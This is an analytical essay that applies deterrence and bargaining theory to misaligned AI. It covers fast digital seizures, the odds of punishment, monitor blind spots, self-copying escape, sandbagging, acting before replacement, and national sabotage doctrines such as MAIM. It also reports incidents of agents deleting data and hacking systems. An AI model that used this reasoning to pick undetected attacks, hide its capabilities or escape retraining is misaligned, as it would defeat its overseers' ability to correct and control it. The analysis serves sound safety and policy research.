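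*Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* estimates that AI agents could generate and test a thousand new methods for factoring large numbers, a problem that matters in codebreaking, in a few minutes and for a few hundred dollars. Nothing outside the computer slows this work, because a computer can check each answer. The paper also credits AI with finding nearly 400,000 new stable materials, which would have taken more than a century at the earlier rate. These are computational predictions, so anyone who wants to use one of the materials still has to make it in a laboratory.

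But an AI may not need a large project to take something valuable. A coding agent deleted PocketOS's database and backups in nine seconds. Publishing a secret takes no longer than sending any other message. The time needed for a fait accompli depends on the steps that humans could notice and interrupt, which may be a small part of the whole effort.

An agent might spend weeks doing a company's ordinary work and learn where the backups are and which accounts can delete them. None of this would look like the start of an attack. If the agent then deleted everything in a minute, the company would have had only that minute to intervene, however long the preparation took. This is the main reason I doubt that the 11 days of the Bun project are much comfort.

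The counterargument is that preparation leaves traces. An agent has to look things up, and a company that monitors its reasoning and tool use may catch it while it is still planning. Humans who recognize the preparation have weeks to respond before the final step, but they have almost no time if it looks just like work the company asked for. How well monitors can tell preparation from assigned work therefore matters more than how fast the agent acts.

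### Which acts are purely digital

Goldstein expects an AI with roughly human-level power to be capable of cyberattacks, chemical and biological terrorism, drone attacks and similar acts. Of these, only a cyberattack can be carried out entirely on computers. A drone has to fly to its target, and chemical or biological weapons need materials and equipment that someone has to obtain and handle.

| Act | What sets the pace | Typical time |
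|---|---|---|
| Publishing a confidential file | Uploading it | Seconds |
| Deleting data | The hosting company's deletion rules | Seconds, or days if there is a built-in delay |
| Copying a large model | The network connection | Minutes to hours |
| Transferring money | The payment system | Seconds to days |
| Getting an employee to approve something | The employee | Minutes to weeks |
| Shipping goods across an ocean | The ship | Weeks |
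| Building a chip factory | Construction and equipment | Years |

The first three acts are purely digital, but they still have physical limits. A model with a trillion parameters, the numbers that determine its behavior, takes up about a terabyte if each is stored in one byte. Sending a terabyte takes about 13 minutes over a connection that carries 10 billion bits per second, a little over two hours at 1 billion, and about 22 hours at 100 million. The imaginary company would be too late in every case, while a company that responded within an hour would be too late only on the fastest connection.

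Money and approvals are digital in form but depend on people and institutions. A bank can hold a payment while somebody checks it, and an employee who gets a thousand messages from an AI can't read any faster. An AI could contact many employees at once, but each of them could report it.

Factories, ships and living things are slower still. A silicon wafer typically spends about three months in a chip factory before it becomes finished chips, and designing an experiment faster does not make cells divide faster. An AI could not secure its own supply of chips before humans had time to respond unless it seized an existing factory. Even then, it would need the factory's workers and suppliers to keep working, or machines that could replace them.

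Physical delay can also hurt the defenders. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* notes that construction of the first Columbia-class submarine, which will carry American nuclear missiles, began in 2020 and is due to finish in 2031, and that even modest changes to nuclear warheads typically take a decade. If humans needed new equipment to respond to an AI, responding would take years.

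Some digital acts cause physical damage. An AI may need only a second to wreck electrical equipment with a command, but replacing a large transformer can take more than a year because a new one has to be manufactured. Such acts are more worrying than a purely digital theft of the same value if people depend on the equipment while it is being replaced.

An act that takes years gives humans time to respond, but they still have to recognize what is happening and, as with China's artificial islands, be willing to stop it. A chip factory that an AI had ordered through ordinary companies would look like any other chip factory.

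## Whether punishment after the fact still deters

Denial fails against an AI that finishes before humans respond, because it has to come in time to stop the act. Punishment can come later. A burglar is usually gone before the police arrive, but the possibility of a later arrest still discourages burglary. Nuclear retaliation is an even clearer case, since it would do nothing for the cities already destroyed. An article from the U.S. Naval Institute (1964) quotes the American defense secretary, Robert McNamara, saying that the United States could absorb a Soviet surprise attack and still launch a strike "fully capable of destroying the Soviet target system". The threat was meant to prevent the attack by ensuring that the Soviet Union would lose more than it gained.

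The possibility of punishment after the fact is a serious objection to the claim that human deterrence of AI has a gap. That claim relies on the idea that a response may not deter if it is known to come too late. But a response that comes too late to prevent an act can still punish it. If humans can find the AI afterwards and take away something it values, how fast it acted may not matter.

### How likely punishment has to be

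Thompson's game of trading or stealing supplies most of what is needed to test the objection. Let E be the AI's payoff from restraint, S its payoff from a seizure that goes unpunished, and P its loss if humans punish it. In Thompson's game the AI can work out whether humans will impose the sanction. Suppose instead that it knows only the chance that they will, q. (Earlier, q was the chance that an attempt at copying would succeed.) The AI refrains if

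E > (1 − q)S − qP,

which is the same as

q > (S − E) / (S + P).

With E = 5, S = 10 and P = 20, q need only exceed 5/30, or one in six, so humans could leave four out of five seizures unpunished and still deter this AI.

Response time isn't a term in the condition, so speed matters only if it changes one of the terms. A one-second theft and a one-year theft with the same payoffs have the same threshold. Delay in punishing can matter similarly, since a two-month investigation won't deter an agent that its company will retire in a month.

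The condition also shows why it is usually better to catch more offenders than to punish them more harshly. If q is 0.1, the AI seizes. Doubling q to 0.2 deters it, but doubling P to 40 instead only makes it indifferent, because an AI that is caught loses its gain as well as receiving the penalty. Criminologists have generally found that people also respond more to the likelihood of arrest than to the length of the sentence.

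This assumes that humans take back what the AI seized, as they do in Thompson's game. If the AI keeps its gain of 10 and receives a penalty of 20, it ends up with −10 instead of −20, and the probability of punishment needed to deter it rises from one in six to one in four. If the penalty is less than 5, the AI does better than it would have through restraint, so even certain punishment won't deter it.

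### How a fast act can escape punishment

A fast act can lower q or P by destroying the means of response, hiding who acted, moving what the AI values out of reach, or leaving humans with no reason to carry out the threat.

Japan tried to destroy the American means of response at Pearl Harbor in December 1941. In about two hours, its aircraft sank or damaged all eight battleships in the harbor. The attack was meant to keep the United States from interfering while Japan seized Southeast Asia. But the American aircraft carriers were at sea, the attackers left the fuel tanks and repair yards alone, and the factories that would build the next fleet were thousands of miles away. The attack was fast and almost a complete surprise, but it did very little to lower q.

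An AI might find the means of response easier to reach, because many of them run on networked computers. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four exercises at the RAND Corporation in which officials, former officials and analysts played the American president's senior security advisers. In the scenario, a cyberattack on vehicles, drones, and water and power systems had killed 26 people in Los Angeles. A week later, the players learned that uncontrolled AI agents were responsible and had spread through such systems worldwide. Many thought an effective response might by then be nearly impossible. The designers had decided in advance how far the agents would spread, so the exercises are evidence of what officials would lack in such a crisis, but not of how likely such a crisis is.

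An AI that disabled the response would be using brute force. The other three ways of escaping punishment matter more for a limited seizure.

In the same exercises, before the players knew who was responsible for the attack, they considered China, terrorists and a rogue AI. They regarded an attack by China as an act of war, which meant preparing to stop China from moving against Taiwan. An attack by a rogue AI meant working closely with China to lock down networks. The players didn't think the United States could do both. An AI that concealed its role might therefore escape punishment and also turn the United States and China, which could have stopped it, against each other.

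In the best-known real case so far, attribution went better than this. Hugging Face disclosed a breach of its systems in July 2026, and Moon (2026), in *OpenAI admits its models hacked Hugging Face on their own*, reported only days later that OpenAI's models had carried it out. OpenAI's technical report on the incident names two models and attributes much of the activity to one of them, an unreleased research model. A delay of a few days is far too long for deterrence by denial, but it doesn't prevent punishment. However, the agents were running on the computers of a company that kept records.

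*Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* doubts that attackers will stay as easy to identify as they are now. A country that fires a nuclear missile can expect to be identified, because satellites detect launches and laboratories can trace nuclear material. A biological weapon that takes a long time to cause symptoms is much harder to trace, and an AI could flood investigators with false evidence about who released it.

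A good average chance of detection can be misleading. According to Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026), Anthropic tested its monitoring on 40 simulated attacks in ten trials. The monitoring missed the same 20 attacks in every trial, and it caught only eight of the others every time. Anthropic puts the overall detection rate at 50 percent, three times the one-in-six threshold. But an AI that knew which attacks the monitoring always missed would choose one of those, and for that attack q would be close to zero. The figures come from a report on Claude Opus 4.6, an earlier model, so Anthropic's current monitoring may do better or worse.

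Humans can sometimes deter AI agents without being able to tell which one acted. If a company knows that one of six agents stole a file, it can retrain all six. The thief can't escape by hiding among the others, so each agent has a reason not to steal, although innocent agents may suffer too. The threat is harder to believe, however, because the company would have to interrupt six jobs instead of one.

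The agent that copies itself to an outside server is the obvious case of moving something valuable out of reach. Suppose 18 of the 20 units it stood to lose came from having nobody left to pursue its goal. Once a copy is running elsewhere, the agent loses only 2 if the company retrains the original. It keeps its gain of 10, so even certain punishment leaves it with 8. That is more than the 5 it would get from restraint, so no value of q deters it.

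This holds only if the copy is safe. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) describes a short period in which an AI has escaped human control but still depends on machines that people can identify. If the company finds the copy in that period, it can take back the gain and impose the full loss. Later, the AI may have spread its files across many devices, perhaps with a dormant copy that restarts when people relax their precautions. So punishing an AI that can hide what it values also has a deadline, which is later than the deadline for denial but could easily pass during an investigation that takes months.

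Some tools for stopping agents have limited reach. Axios describes a product from the software company MuleSoft that blocks the credentials an agent needs to do its work. This could penalize an agent that works through a company's accounts, but an escaped copy with its own accounts would lose nothing.

In the remaining case, humans could punish the AI but would rather not. The less of the loss they can still recover, the less they gain by responding, and some responses are extremely destructive. Vermeer estimates that covering an area the size of the contiguous United States with strong electromagnetic pulses would take roughly 50 to 100 nuclear detonations. Other nuclear powers might mistake the detonations for an attack and retaliate, and an AI with shielded equipment or backups could recover while people were still without electricity.

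An AI would know that no government would ruin itself to punish the seizure of one data center. For a seizure of that size, humans need a penalty they could impose without ruining themselves.

### Wohlstetter and the force that survives

Nuclear strategists faced a version of this problem in the 1950s, when many people assumed that two countries with hydrogen bombs would automatically deter each other. The journalist Richard Rovere wrote that even if the Soviet Union had ten thousand warheads and a missile for each, and the United States had only ten bombs and ten obsolete bombers, only an insane adventurer would attack.

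In *The Delicate Balance of Terror*, Wohlstetter (1958) answered that the ten bombers would probably never take off. Even if the United States dispersed them to ten places and gave each a very strong shelter, a bomber's chance of surviving the attack directed at it would be about one in a million. Only the part of an arsenal that is still usable after the enemy has struck can deter. Strategists call this second-strike capability. This report uses the more general term "surviving response" for the capacity to retaliate that remains after the other side has struck first.

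The best support for the objection that speed needn't defeat deterrence is the standard example of a submarine carrying nuclear missiles. An enemy that can't find the submarine can't destroy it, however fast the enemy's missiles are. The submarine can also retaliate a day or a week later, so an attacker gains nothing against it by being fast.

But Wohlstetter said a retaliatory force had to clear six hurdles, and survival was only one of them. He thought the new Polaris submarines would survive well but might never receive the order to fire, because an enemy could jam long-distance radio or destroy the communication centers. Britain's solution is for each prime minister to write sealed letters telling its submarine commanders what to do if an attack has destroyed the government.

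### What the human counterpart would need

Wohlstetter's hurdles translate fairly well to a human response against an AI.

| Hurdle | Nuclear submarine | Human response to an AI |
|---|---|---|
| Operate in peacetime at a bearable cost | Pay for crews and bases, and avoid accidents | Keep switches working without shutting things down by mistake |
| Survive the first strike | Stay hidden at sea | Keep controls off any network the AI can reach |
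| Decide and pass on the order | Receive it despite jamming | Have officials and engineers who can communicate without the AI |
| Reach the target | Have missiles with enough range | Know where the AI is running and be able to get there |
| Get past active defenses | Evade interceptors | Overcome the AI's efforts to deceive staff or keep them out |
| Do damage despite protection | Destroy sheltered targets | Find the backup copies |

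If humans have a 75 percent chance of clearing each of six independent hurdles, their chance of clearing all six is 0.75⁶, or about 18 percent, barely above the one in six needed to deter the AI in the example. If their chance at just one hurdle falls to 50 percent, the total falls to about 12 percent and the AI goes ahead with the seizure.

The players in the RAND exercises asked for manual backups, secure communications, and shutdown switches built physically into machines, all of which would help at the early hurdles. Gruetzemacher similarly wants humans to control physical shutdown switches for power infrastructure. Physical switches are appealing because they rely on facts an AI can't change by being clever, such as any computer's need for electricity.

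Cutting the AI's electricity is a poor threat if the same cut would shut down hospitals. Gruetzemacher therefore also recommends preparing backup power and supplies of food and medicine so that a shutdown would do less harm. Decision-makers who expected to get through a shutdown would be more likely to order one, which would make the threat more credible even if the switch itself were no better.

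Axios describes a 2024 proposal from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington research institute, for AI chips that work only with a valid license. Humans could then punish an AI by refusing to renew the license, without entering the building where it was running. But the institute says that existing versions of the technology would need strengthening against sophisticated attempts to get around them, and that countries with the best chips would have to coordinate to put the mechanism in all of them. An AI with access to chips that lacked the mechanism could ignore the threat.

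The institutions that give the orders may be the hardest to keep separate. A government whose AI agents route its calls, draft its instructions and schedule its power station crews might have a working offline switch but no reliable way to tell anyone to pull it. A second set of telephones is cheap, but it is expensive to keep officials who still know how to run a power grid without AI, and in most years the money would seem wasted.

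Gruetzemacher argues that such preparations would deter an AI planning to take control, because it would be less certain of success. That seems right if the AI is uncertain. But Wohlstetter criticized commentators who assumed that because they were uncertain about a Soviet attack, the Soviet Union must be too. An attacker knows its own abilities, can study the defender's weaknesses and chooses when to attack. An AI may also have read the defender's plans. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* points out that developers train models on public discussions of how to detect and counter them, which it compares to giving an adversary one's war plans. It also suggests preparing many different kinds of response, so that an AI can't defeat them all with a single discovery.

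### Doubts that any response would survive

Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, compares a nuclear standoff with the race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do any mental task a human can. Two rivals decide when to deploy it. The first to succeed wins everything, but a failure is a disaster for both. Let π be the chance of success, I the cost of deploying and D the cost of the disaster. A rival deploys first once the prize is worth more than

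I / π.

For a nuclear first strike, with π now the chance of disarming the enemy, the prize has to be worth more than

(I + (1 − π)D) / π.

With π = 0.5, I = 10 and D = 1,000, the threshold is 20 in the AGI race and 1,020 in the nuclear standoff. Doubling D, the size of the disaster, raises the nuclear threshold to 2,020 but leaves the AGI threshold at 20. The size of the disaster deters a nuclear strike because a country that holds back avoids it. In the AGI race, a rival that holds back still suffers the disaster if the other side deploys and fails, so D does not affect the threshold.

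Tan also finds no credible second strike in the AGI race, because the model assumes, without proving it, that the winner would dominate the loser completely. The players are rival developers or states, and nobody in the model threatens an AI. Still, the assumption is worrying, because if AGI would let one state rule out retaliation by another, a misaligned AGI acting for itself might be able to rule out retaliation by everyone.

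In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) argue that the United States should not rely on winning such a race. They recommend making its AI industry more resilient and developing ways to counter rivals' AI-enabled weapons, much as earlier measures stabilized the nuclear rivalry. Their strategy is also about states, but it suggests that a response's survival depends partly on what the defender builds beforehand, as Wohlstetter argued about bombers.

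The pessimists' argument is much stronger for a takeover than for a limited seizure. If an AI takes one thing and leaves the rest of society working, it has not removed the means of punishment, and humans may have months to find the AI. They could still fail to punish it because they can't identify it, can't reach what it values, or don't want to bear the consequences of punishing it.

D drops out because nobody is deterred by a loss they expect anyway, which is also why a threat needs an assurance. Suppose the AI in the example expects its developer to replace it soon and regards that as a loss of 20. Its payoff from restraint, E, is then −20 instead of 5, and the threshold for q rises from 1/6 to 1. Unless punishment is certain, the AI does better by acting than by holding back. Gruetzemacher similarly predicts that AIs that know they will soon be replaced may take large risks even if humans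 have made a takeover difficult.

### AIs that do not mind being shut down

Some AIs may lose almost nothing by being shut down. A company might start an agent for a single task and plan to close it when the task is done, so shutting it down after the fact would be no penalty. Developers also have good reason to train models to accept shutdown calmly, because such models are easier to stop. If that training succeeds completely, the threat of shutdown no longer deters the model from anything.

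An AI can be indifferent to shutdown and still care about what it achieves. Suppose P is 0 but humans can take back whatever the AI seizes. The AI gets 10 if it keeps what it seized, 0 if it loses it, and 5 if it shows restraint, so a better than even chance of losing the gain deters it. Similarly, an agent taking a test might not care what happens to it afterwards, but it has little reason to cheat if its developer will probably cancel the score. This kind of threat doesn't work when nobody can undo the result.

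The agents that attacked Hugging Face may have been in roughly this position. OpenAI says their actions were a byproduct of trying to solve cybersecurity tests. The headline of TechRadar's *OpenAI reveals more on Hugging Face AI hack incident* says they considered the risks of the attack and portrays them as willing to do whatever their goal required. That is weak evidence about punishment, because an agent can consider the risk that an attack will fail without expecting to be punished for attacking.

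Gruetzemacher cites research in which AI systems resisted shutdown, so the threat of shutdown might influence what they do. But if an AI resists only because shutdown would stop it from finishing its task, the threat loses its force once the task is done. A burglar who gets away still has years of freedom to lose, whereas an AI that has achieved its only aim may have nothing left to lose. The faster it works, the sooner it reaches that point.

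Suppose an AI can copy itself, and each copy, including the original, cares only about its own survival. The original then gains nothing by making a copy elsewhere, so even a mild threat of shutdown should deter it from trying. But if a copy does get out, humans can't control it by threatening the original, because the copy doesn't care what happens to the original.

Copies of a model that share a goal are harder to deter. Suppose a thousand copies are working toward the same goal, and the company would set that goal back by 20 units if it shut them all down. One copy seizes something that advances the goal by 10 units, and the company shuts down only that copy. The shutdown sets the goal back by about a thousandth of 20 units, or 0.02, so the seizure was well worth it even if punishment was certain.

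The company could threaten to shut down all thousand copies, which would restore the full penalty. But carrying out the threat would cut off every customer, including those whose copies had done nothing wrong. A company with a few test users might shut them all down over one theft. If hospitals and banks relied on the model, the company would probably look for a reason not to shut it down, and an AI that understood the business could count on that.

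## Growth in capability as an accomplished fact

A fait accompli does not have to take anything from the other side. In October 2006 North Korea tested a nuclear weapon, after the United States had spent years trying to stop it from getting one. No land changed hands, but the test made a war to overthrow the North Korean government much harder to win. This was a power shift, a change over time in who would win a conflict.

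An AI could confront humans with the same kind of accomplished fact. An agent might use idle computing power at night to train a better version of itself. By the time the company found out, the agent might have become so good at evading shutdown that it could ignore the company's threats, even though no files or money were missing.

### Arming in secret

Debs and Monteiro (2014), in *Known Unknowns*, point out that most large, rapid power shifts come from military investments that states choose to make, not from economic growth. In their model, a state may arm, and a rival may start a preventive war to stop it before it grows stronger. If the rival can see the investment, the threat of war deters the state from arming and peace prevails. If the investment may go undetected, the state may be tempted to finish it in secret and present the result as a fait accompli. Knowing this, the rival may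 attack without conclusive evidence that the state is arming.

A hypothetical example shows why secrecy matters so much. Suppose a rival would lose 10 if a state finished a weapon, and 4 if it launched a preventive strike, which would destroy the project. The weapon is worth 2 to the state building it, which has to put 1 into the project.

If the state builds and the rival can see the project, the rival strikes, because it loses 4 by striking and 10 by not striking. The state foresees this and doesn't build, so nobody fights.

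When the rival can't see the project, no fixed policy works for either side. If the rival never struck, the state would build. If the state always built, the rival would always strike, so the state would stop building and the rival would have nothing to strike. In the only stable outcome, both sides act unpredictably. The state builds 40 percent of the time, so the rival loses an average of 4 by waiting, the same as by striking. The rival strikes half the time, so the state gains an average of 1 from the project, the same as it spends on it. War therefore breaks out half the time, and 60 percent of the strikes hit a state that was building nothing.

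If the rival loses 2 instead of 4 by striking, the state builds only 20 percent of the time, so it finishes fewer weapons. But the rival still strikes half the time, and the share of its strikes that are mistakes rises to 80 percent.

Iraq's history shows that states can both miss a rival's growing capability and go to war over one that no longer exists. Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981 to stop Iraq from developing nuclear weapons. Iraq then tried to enrich uranium in secret, and inspectors uncovered the full extent of this only after the 1991 war. In 2003 the United States and its allies invaded Iraq largely over weapons programs that it had abandoned years earlier.

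### Why a sudden shift can defeat a bargain

In Debs and Monteiro's model, a state can decide not to arm. In *War as a Commitment Problem*, Powell also considers shifts in power that will happen whatever anyone decides, and finds that they can cause a war even when neither side hides anything.

Two hypothetical states divide 100 units of revenue this year and another 100 next year. If they fight this year, the winner takes everything in both years, but the fighting destroys a fifth of the revenue, leaving 160. The established state has a 90 percent chance of winning now, so war is worth 144 to it and 16 to the rising state. Both would prefer a peaceful split that gives the established state 150 and the rising state 50.

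Next year, however, the rising state will have a 90 percent chance of winning. Even if the established state takes all of this year's revenue, it needs at least 50 of next year's to collect 150. But the rising state could fight next year for an expected 72 (0.9 × 80), so it would keep at least that much and leave at most 28. It can promise more today, but nothing will force it to keep that promise. The established state can therefore count on at most 128 from peace, so it attacks.

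The outcome depends on how far the balance moves before the second year.

| Rising state's chance of winning next year | What it could expect from fighting next year | Most the established state can get by waiting | Value to the established state of fighting now |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% (no shift) | 8 | 192 | 144 |
| 60% | 48 | 152 | 144 |
| 70% | 56 | 144 | 144 |
| 90% | 72 | 128 | 144 |

Powell's general condition compares the shift with the saving from peace. Bargaining breaks down if, from one round to the next, the amount the rising side could secure by fighting grows by more than the two sides together save by not fighting. Let Δ be the rise in its chance of winning and d the fraction that war destroys. If the dispute continues indefinitely, both sides care a great deal about the future and the shift happens all at once, war follows when

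Δ(1 − d) > d.

If war destroys a fifth of what is at stake, a jump of more than 25 percentage points is enough to meet the condition. The two-year example needed a bigger jump because the rising state could offer a whole year's revenue, half of everything there was to divide. Speed matters as well as size, since a rise of 50 points spread evenly over ten rounds would be only 5 points per round and would not meet the condition.

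Powell also describes a reason for war that does not depend on a shift in power. Deterrence costs money every year, and a state may decide that it would be cheaper to remove the threat once. In 1953 President Eisenhower worried in a letter that the expense of deterring the Soviet Union indefinitely would "either drive us to war" or into a form of dictatorship. The offline switches and spare crews needed for a surviving response are also a permanent expense, and a government tired of paying for them might prefer to shut an AI down while it still could.

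### Goldstein's case for sudden shifts

Goldstein applies the same bargaining model to humans and AIs of roughly human-level power, since a vastly stronger AI would have little reason to bargain. An AI whose power grew rapidly could pass through the range where the model applies before anyone had negotiated anything.

Goldstein gives three reasons to expect power to shift toward AI. The first is scaling laws, the regular patterns in how models improve as developers use more data and computing power. The second is emergent capabilities, which weaker models lack almost entirely and which appear abruptly in stronger ones. The third is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build better AI systems, which then speed up the next round.

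Scaling laws describe fairly smooth growth, and Powell's condition suggests that two sides can often reach a bargain during a smooth shift in power. The case for war therefore depends more on emergent capabilities and self-improvement, which could produce a jump in capability.

Some bargains would themselves shift power. Goldstein's examples are bargains over an AI's right to improve itself and over humans' ability to switch it off. Goldstein sees no obvious compromise on self-improvement, since allowing even a little of it shifts power slightly.

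Powell's account of earlier work by the political scientist James Fearon suggests that this is too pessimistic about small steps. In Fearon's model, two states bargain over land that makes its owner stronger. As long as each piece of land changes the balance of power only slightly, they never fight, because one keeps making demands that leave the other as well off conceding as fighting, and the other keeps conceding. The bargaining can fail when the land includes something like a mountain pass, which changes the balance abruptly. In Powell's version the jump has to be fairly large, at least 25 points if war destroys a fifth of the total.

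By this reasoning, humans and an AI might well agree on modest amounts of extra training. An off-switch is more like the mountain pass, because humans could lose most of their control in one step by giving it up. Peace through small concessions may not be good for humans, since they could give up nearly everything without ever reaching a point where fighting would have been worthwhile.

Debs and Monteiro find that visibility brings peace because the state can respond to a threat by not arming. If AI grows stronger because companies are competing to improve it, the AI can't commit to stopping the growth, so threatening it won't work and the threat would have to be directed at the companies. Without such a threat, measuring the growth accurately may only tell humans how soon they need to act.

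### How abrupt recent progress has been

Goldstein's evidence on scaling and emergence comes from studies published in 2020 and 2022, and much more is now available. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (November 2026), Pachocki published OpenAI's record of perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text (lower is better). The measurements were taken after pretraining, when a model learns from a huge body of text, and before the further training that teaches it to carry out tasks.

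In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for the evaluation organization METR, Cotra and Denain (2026) examined the perplexity of 13 models on the same sample of OpenAI's own code. The logarithm of perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until early 2026. Since February 2026 it has fallen by about 0.156 a year, so an improvement that used to take a year now takes about seven weeks.

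The new rate of growth could reflect a one-time catch-up. In *gw's Shortform*, a comment on the forum LessWrong, gw (2026) argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed its problems and applied two years of accumulated research at once. If so, the new rate may not last. But in Powell's model, a single jump in power can be enough to cause a war, even if growth is slow before and after it.

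A better reason for caution is that perplexity is an incomplete measure. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) published Anthropic's own record in response and noted that the measure does not depend on reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn to solve problems and write code. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), a Swedish news report, says that two broader indices of capability show no break matching the one in OpenAI's data. METR's tentative explanation is that models differ in how well they use additional output.

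Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026) had already found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four broader metrics and attributed it to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Overall, there is good evidence that AI is improving faster, but weaker evidence that its abilities have jumped.

Self-improvement has also begun to look less hypothetical, although people are still involved. METR (2026) cites two self-reported estimates of how much AI multiplies researchers' productivity, about four times and about two times, and notes that both sources urge great caution. Anthropic reports that its contributors merge eight times as much code a day as before AI. According to one of METR's *Notes*, this implies, under standard economic assumptions, that coding agents alone have made individual researchers more than twice as productive.

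None of these figures measures power in Goldstein's sense, the chance of winning a conflict, and Goldstein notes that there is no obvious way to convert a test score into that chance. A small improvement could greatly increase a model's chance of winning if it let the model find a hole in its company's monitoring. Even a large improvement might add little if humans kept control of the electricity.

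### Reasons to act early, hide or hurry

Humans who expect to lose power have a reason to act while they are still ahead. A company might stop training a model that has done nothing wrong, because it fears that the next version will be too capable to stop. A government might order a whole industry to do the same. Some of these actions would target systems that were never going to cause trouble, just as a rival that can't see whether a state is arming may act against one that isn't.

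An AI that foresees this has a reason to hide its growth. It could do badly on purpose in tests of dangerous abilities, or behave well whenever it suspects a test of its intentions, but it would need to recognize the tests. In November 2026 METR reported on an investigation of 19 tests of alignment (whether a model's aims and conduct are what its makers want) and 36 tests of capability. It found that recent models are increasingly able to tell the two kinds apart, often because a setting looks fake or a task looks like a trap. This is evidence that models have an ability they would need in order to hide their growth, but it isn't evidence that they are hiding anything.

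The other response is to hurry. Suppose an AI has a 30 percent chance of escaping today and expects a 60 percent chance in a year. If there is no risk that humans will discover its aims in the meantime, it does better to wait. But if it thinks there is a 70 percent chance that they will discover its aims and retrain it first, waiting gives it only an 18 percent chance of escaping (0.3 × 0.6), so it tries now.

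Better detection can therefore provoke the escape attempt it was meant to prevent. The company can avoid this by also making immediate escape harder. If it cut the AI's chance of escaping today from 30 percent to 15, the AI would do better to wait, and the company would probably catch it while it waited.

Goldstein treats AI as one party that grows stronger over time, but a particular model usually doesn't get stronger. Its developer replaces it with a stronger model, which may have different goals. A misaligned model in this position is more like the established state in Powell's example than the rising one. Unless it expects its successor to share its goals, its best chance to act may be now, before humans start using the successor to watch it.

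Early human action may also be hard to keep limited. Goldstein argues that wars between states stay limited partly because both sides recognize the same stopping places, such as a coastline, and that humans and AI may lack anything similar. In Goldstein's illustrative game, each side gets 0.4 if both hold back and 0.1 if neither does. If only one holds back, it gets nothing and the other gets 0.3. Holding back is the better choice only for a side that thinks the other is more likely than not to do the same. An AI that can't tell a two-week pause from permanent shutdown may respond to both in the same way.

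Other models of power shifts are less pessimistic. *Peaceful Uncertainty* drops the usual assumption that states know what shifts are coming, and instead has them estimate the future from past and present capabilities. In this model, power shifts still cause some wars, but fewer than the standard models predict. This seems relevant to AI because its future strength is so hard to estimate, although people who are unsure can also panic.

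*Hedging for Better Bets* finds that a declining state can avoid preventive war, even under a large power shift, by containing the rising state to a limited degree. Containment reduces the rising state's incentive to fake cooperation, so the declining state can put more trust in the cooperation it sees. A company could apply the same idea to its models. If good behavior in testing earned a model unrestricted access, a misaligned model would have every reason to behave well until then. It would gain less by faking if each test earned it only slightly more access.

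In the same model, preventive war can still be rational when the declining side knows that the other's goals are incompatible with its own. The model therefore supports limited restrictions on an AI whose aims are unknown, but is much less reassuring about one that humans have already found to be misaligned.

### Threatening to sabotage a rival's project

Governments face the same timing problem with one another. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue that a state will feel threatened if a rival is close to building superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than humans at nearly all intellectual tasks. The rival may use the AI to dominate everyone else, or it may lose control of the AI and put everyone in danger. A state that waits until the system is finished may be too late to prevent either outcome.

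They expect states to respond by sabotaging such projects, and call the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. The name echoes mutual assured destruction, the nuclear standoff in which neither side can attack without being destroyed in return. A state could start by spying, then covertly corrupt a rival's training runs, then openly launch cyberattacks on data centers or power plants, and finally use missiles. If each government expects its rivals to do this, it has little reason to start a race for superintelligence. In the terms used here, MAIM is mainly deterrence by denial, because the threat is to make the project fail.

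The authors think this is already the default because large data centers are so exposed. Builders can't protect one above ground from hypersonic missiles, and building one underground could take three to five times as long. They want states to keep it that way and make the standoff safer by agreeing on which responses count as more serious, placing data centers far from cities, and allowing inspections.

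They most want to deter what they call an intelligence recursion, in which AI carries out AI research with no human involvement. They imagine one AI that does world-class research at 100 times human speed, copied 10,000 times. Even if research became only ten times as fast as today's, a decade of progress would fit into a year.

*Refining MAIM* (2025), a critique from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), argues that this red line comes far too late. A state that waits for a rival to fully automate research may have very little time before the rival turns that into a decisive advantage. There may also be no clear moment when a state crosses the line, because AI takes over research gradually and a government could expand its role in small steps, never giving rivals a good occasion to act.

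An earlier red line would have other problems. A model built to be good at programming will probably also be good at AI research, so a rule against one might ban the other. Developers struggle to predict what their own next model will do, and they can improve a model considerably after its main training. A foreign government would have to judge all this from a distance. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) similarly observe that AI is harder to count than planes or missiles, and that even an unjustified fear of a shift in power could make states quick to attack in a crisis.

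MIRI also finds the plan circular, because the threat of sabotage is supposed to give states the leverage to demand inspections, but they may need inspections to know when to carry out the threat. Sabotage may also only cause delay, since developers can return to a copy of a model saved before the attack. Even Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's nuclear program, probably affected only about 11 percent of the centrifuges it could have reached. A government that expects superintelligence to bring permanent security might accept a delay and keep going.

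In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (September 2025), Hendrycks and Khoja replied to these and other critics. They say that most projections put the time from recursion to superintelligence at months to years, long enough to intervene, and that if this proves wrong, inspections could support an earlier red line. They also deny that deterrence needs precise red lines. American generals have suggested that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack could bring a nuclear response, without specifying how destructive, and nobody has used a cyberattack to take down the American power grid.

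The reply is right that a vague threat can deter. But the comparison with the power grid is weak, because everybody would notice a blackout. A state could automate most of its research over several months before outsiders agreed that anything had changed. Several months is also less time than it sounds, since the Australian authorities took about three months to hear about the OpenAI agent on their health statistics website.

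Some critics objected that MAIM lacks the reliable retaliation that makes nuclear deterrence work. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that MAIM doesn't need retaliation, since states would sabotage a project before it was finished, whether or not anyone could tell who had done it. This answers the objection but makes detection more important, because sabotage would probably fail if it came a week after the project succeeded, whereas a state can still retaliate from a submarine a week after an attack.

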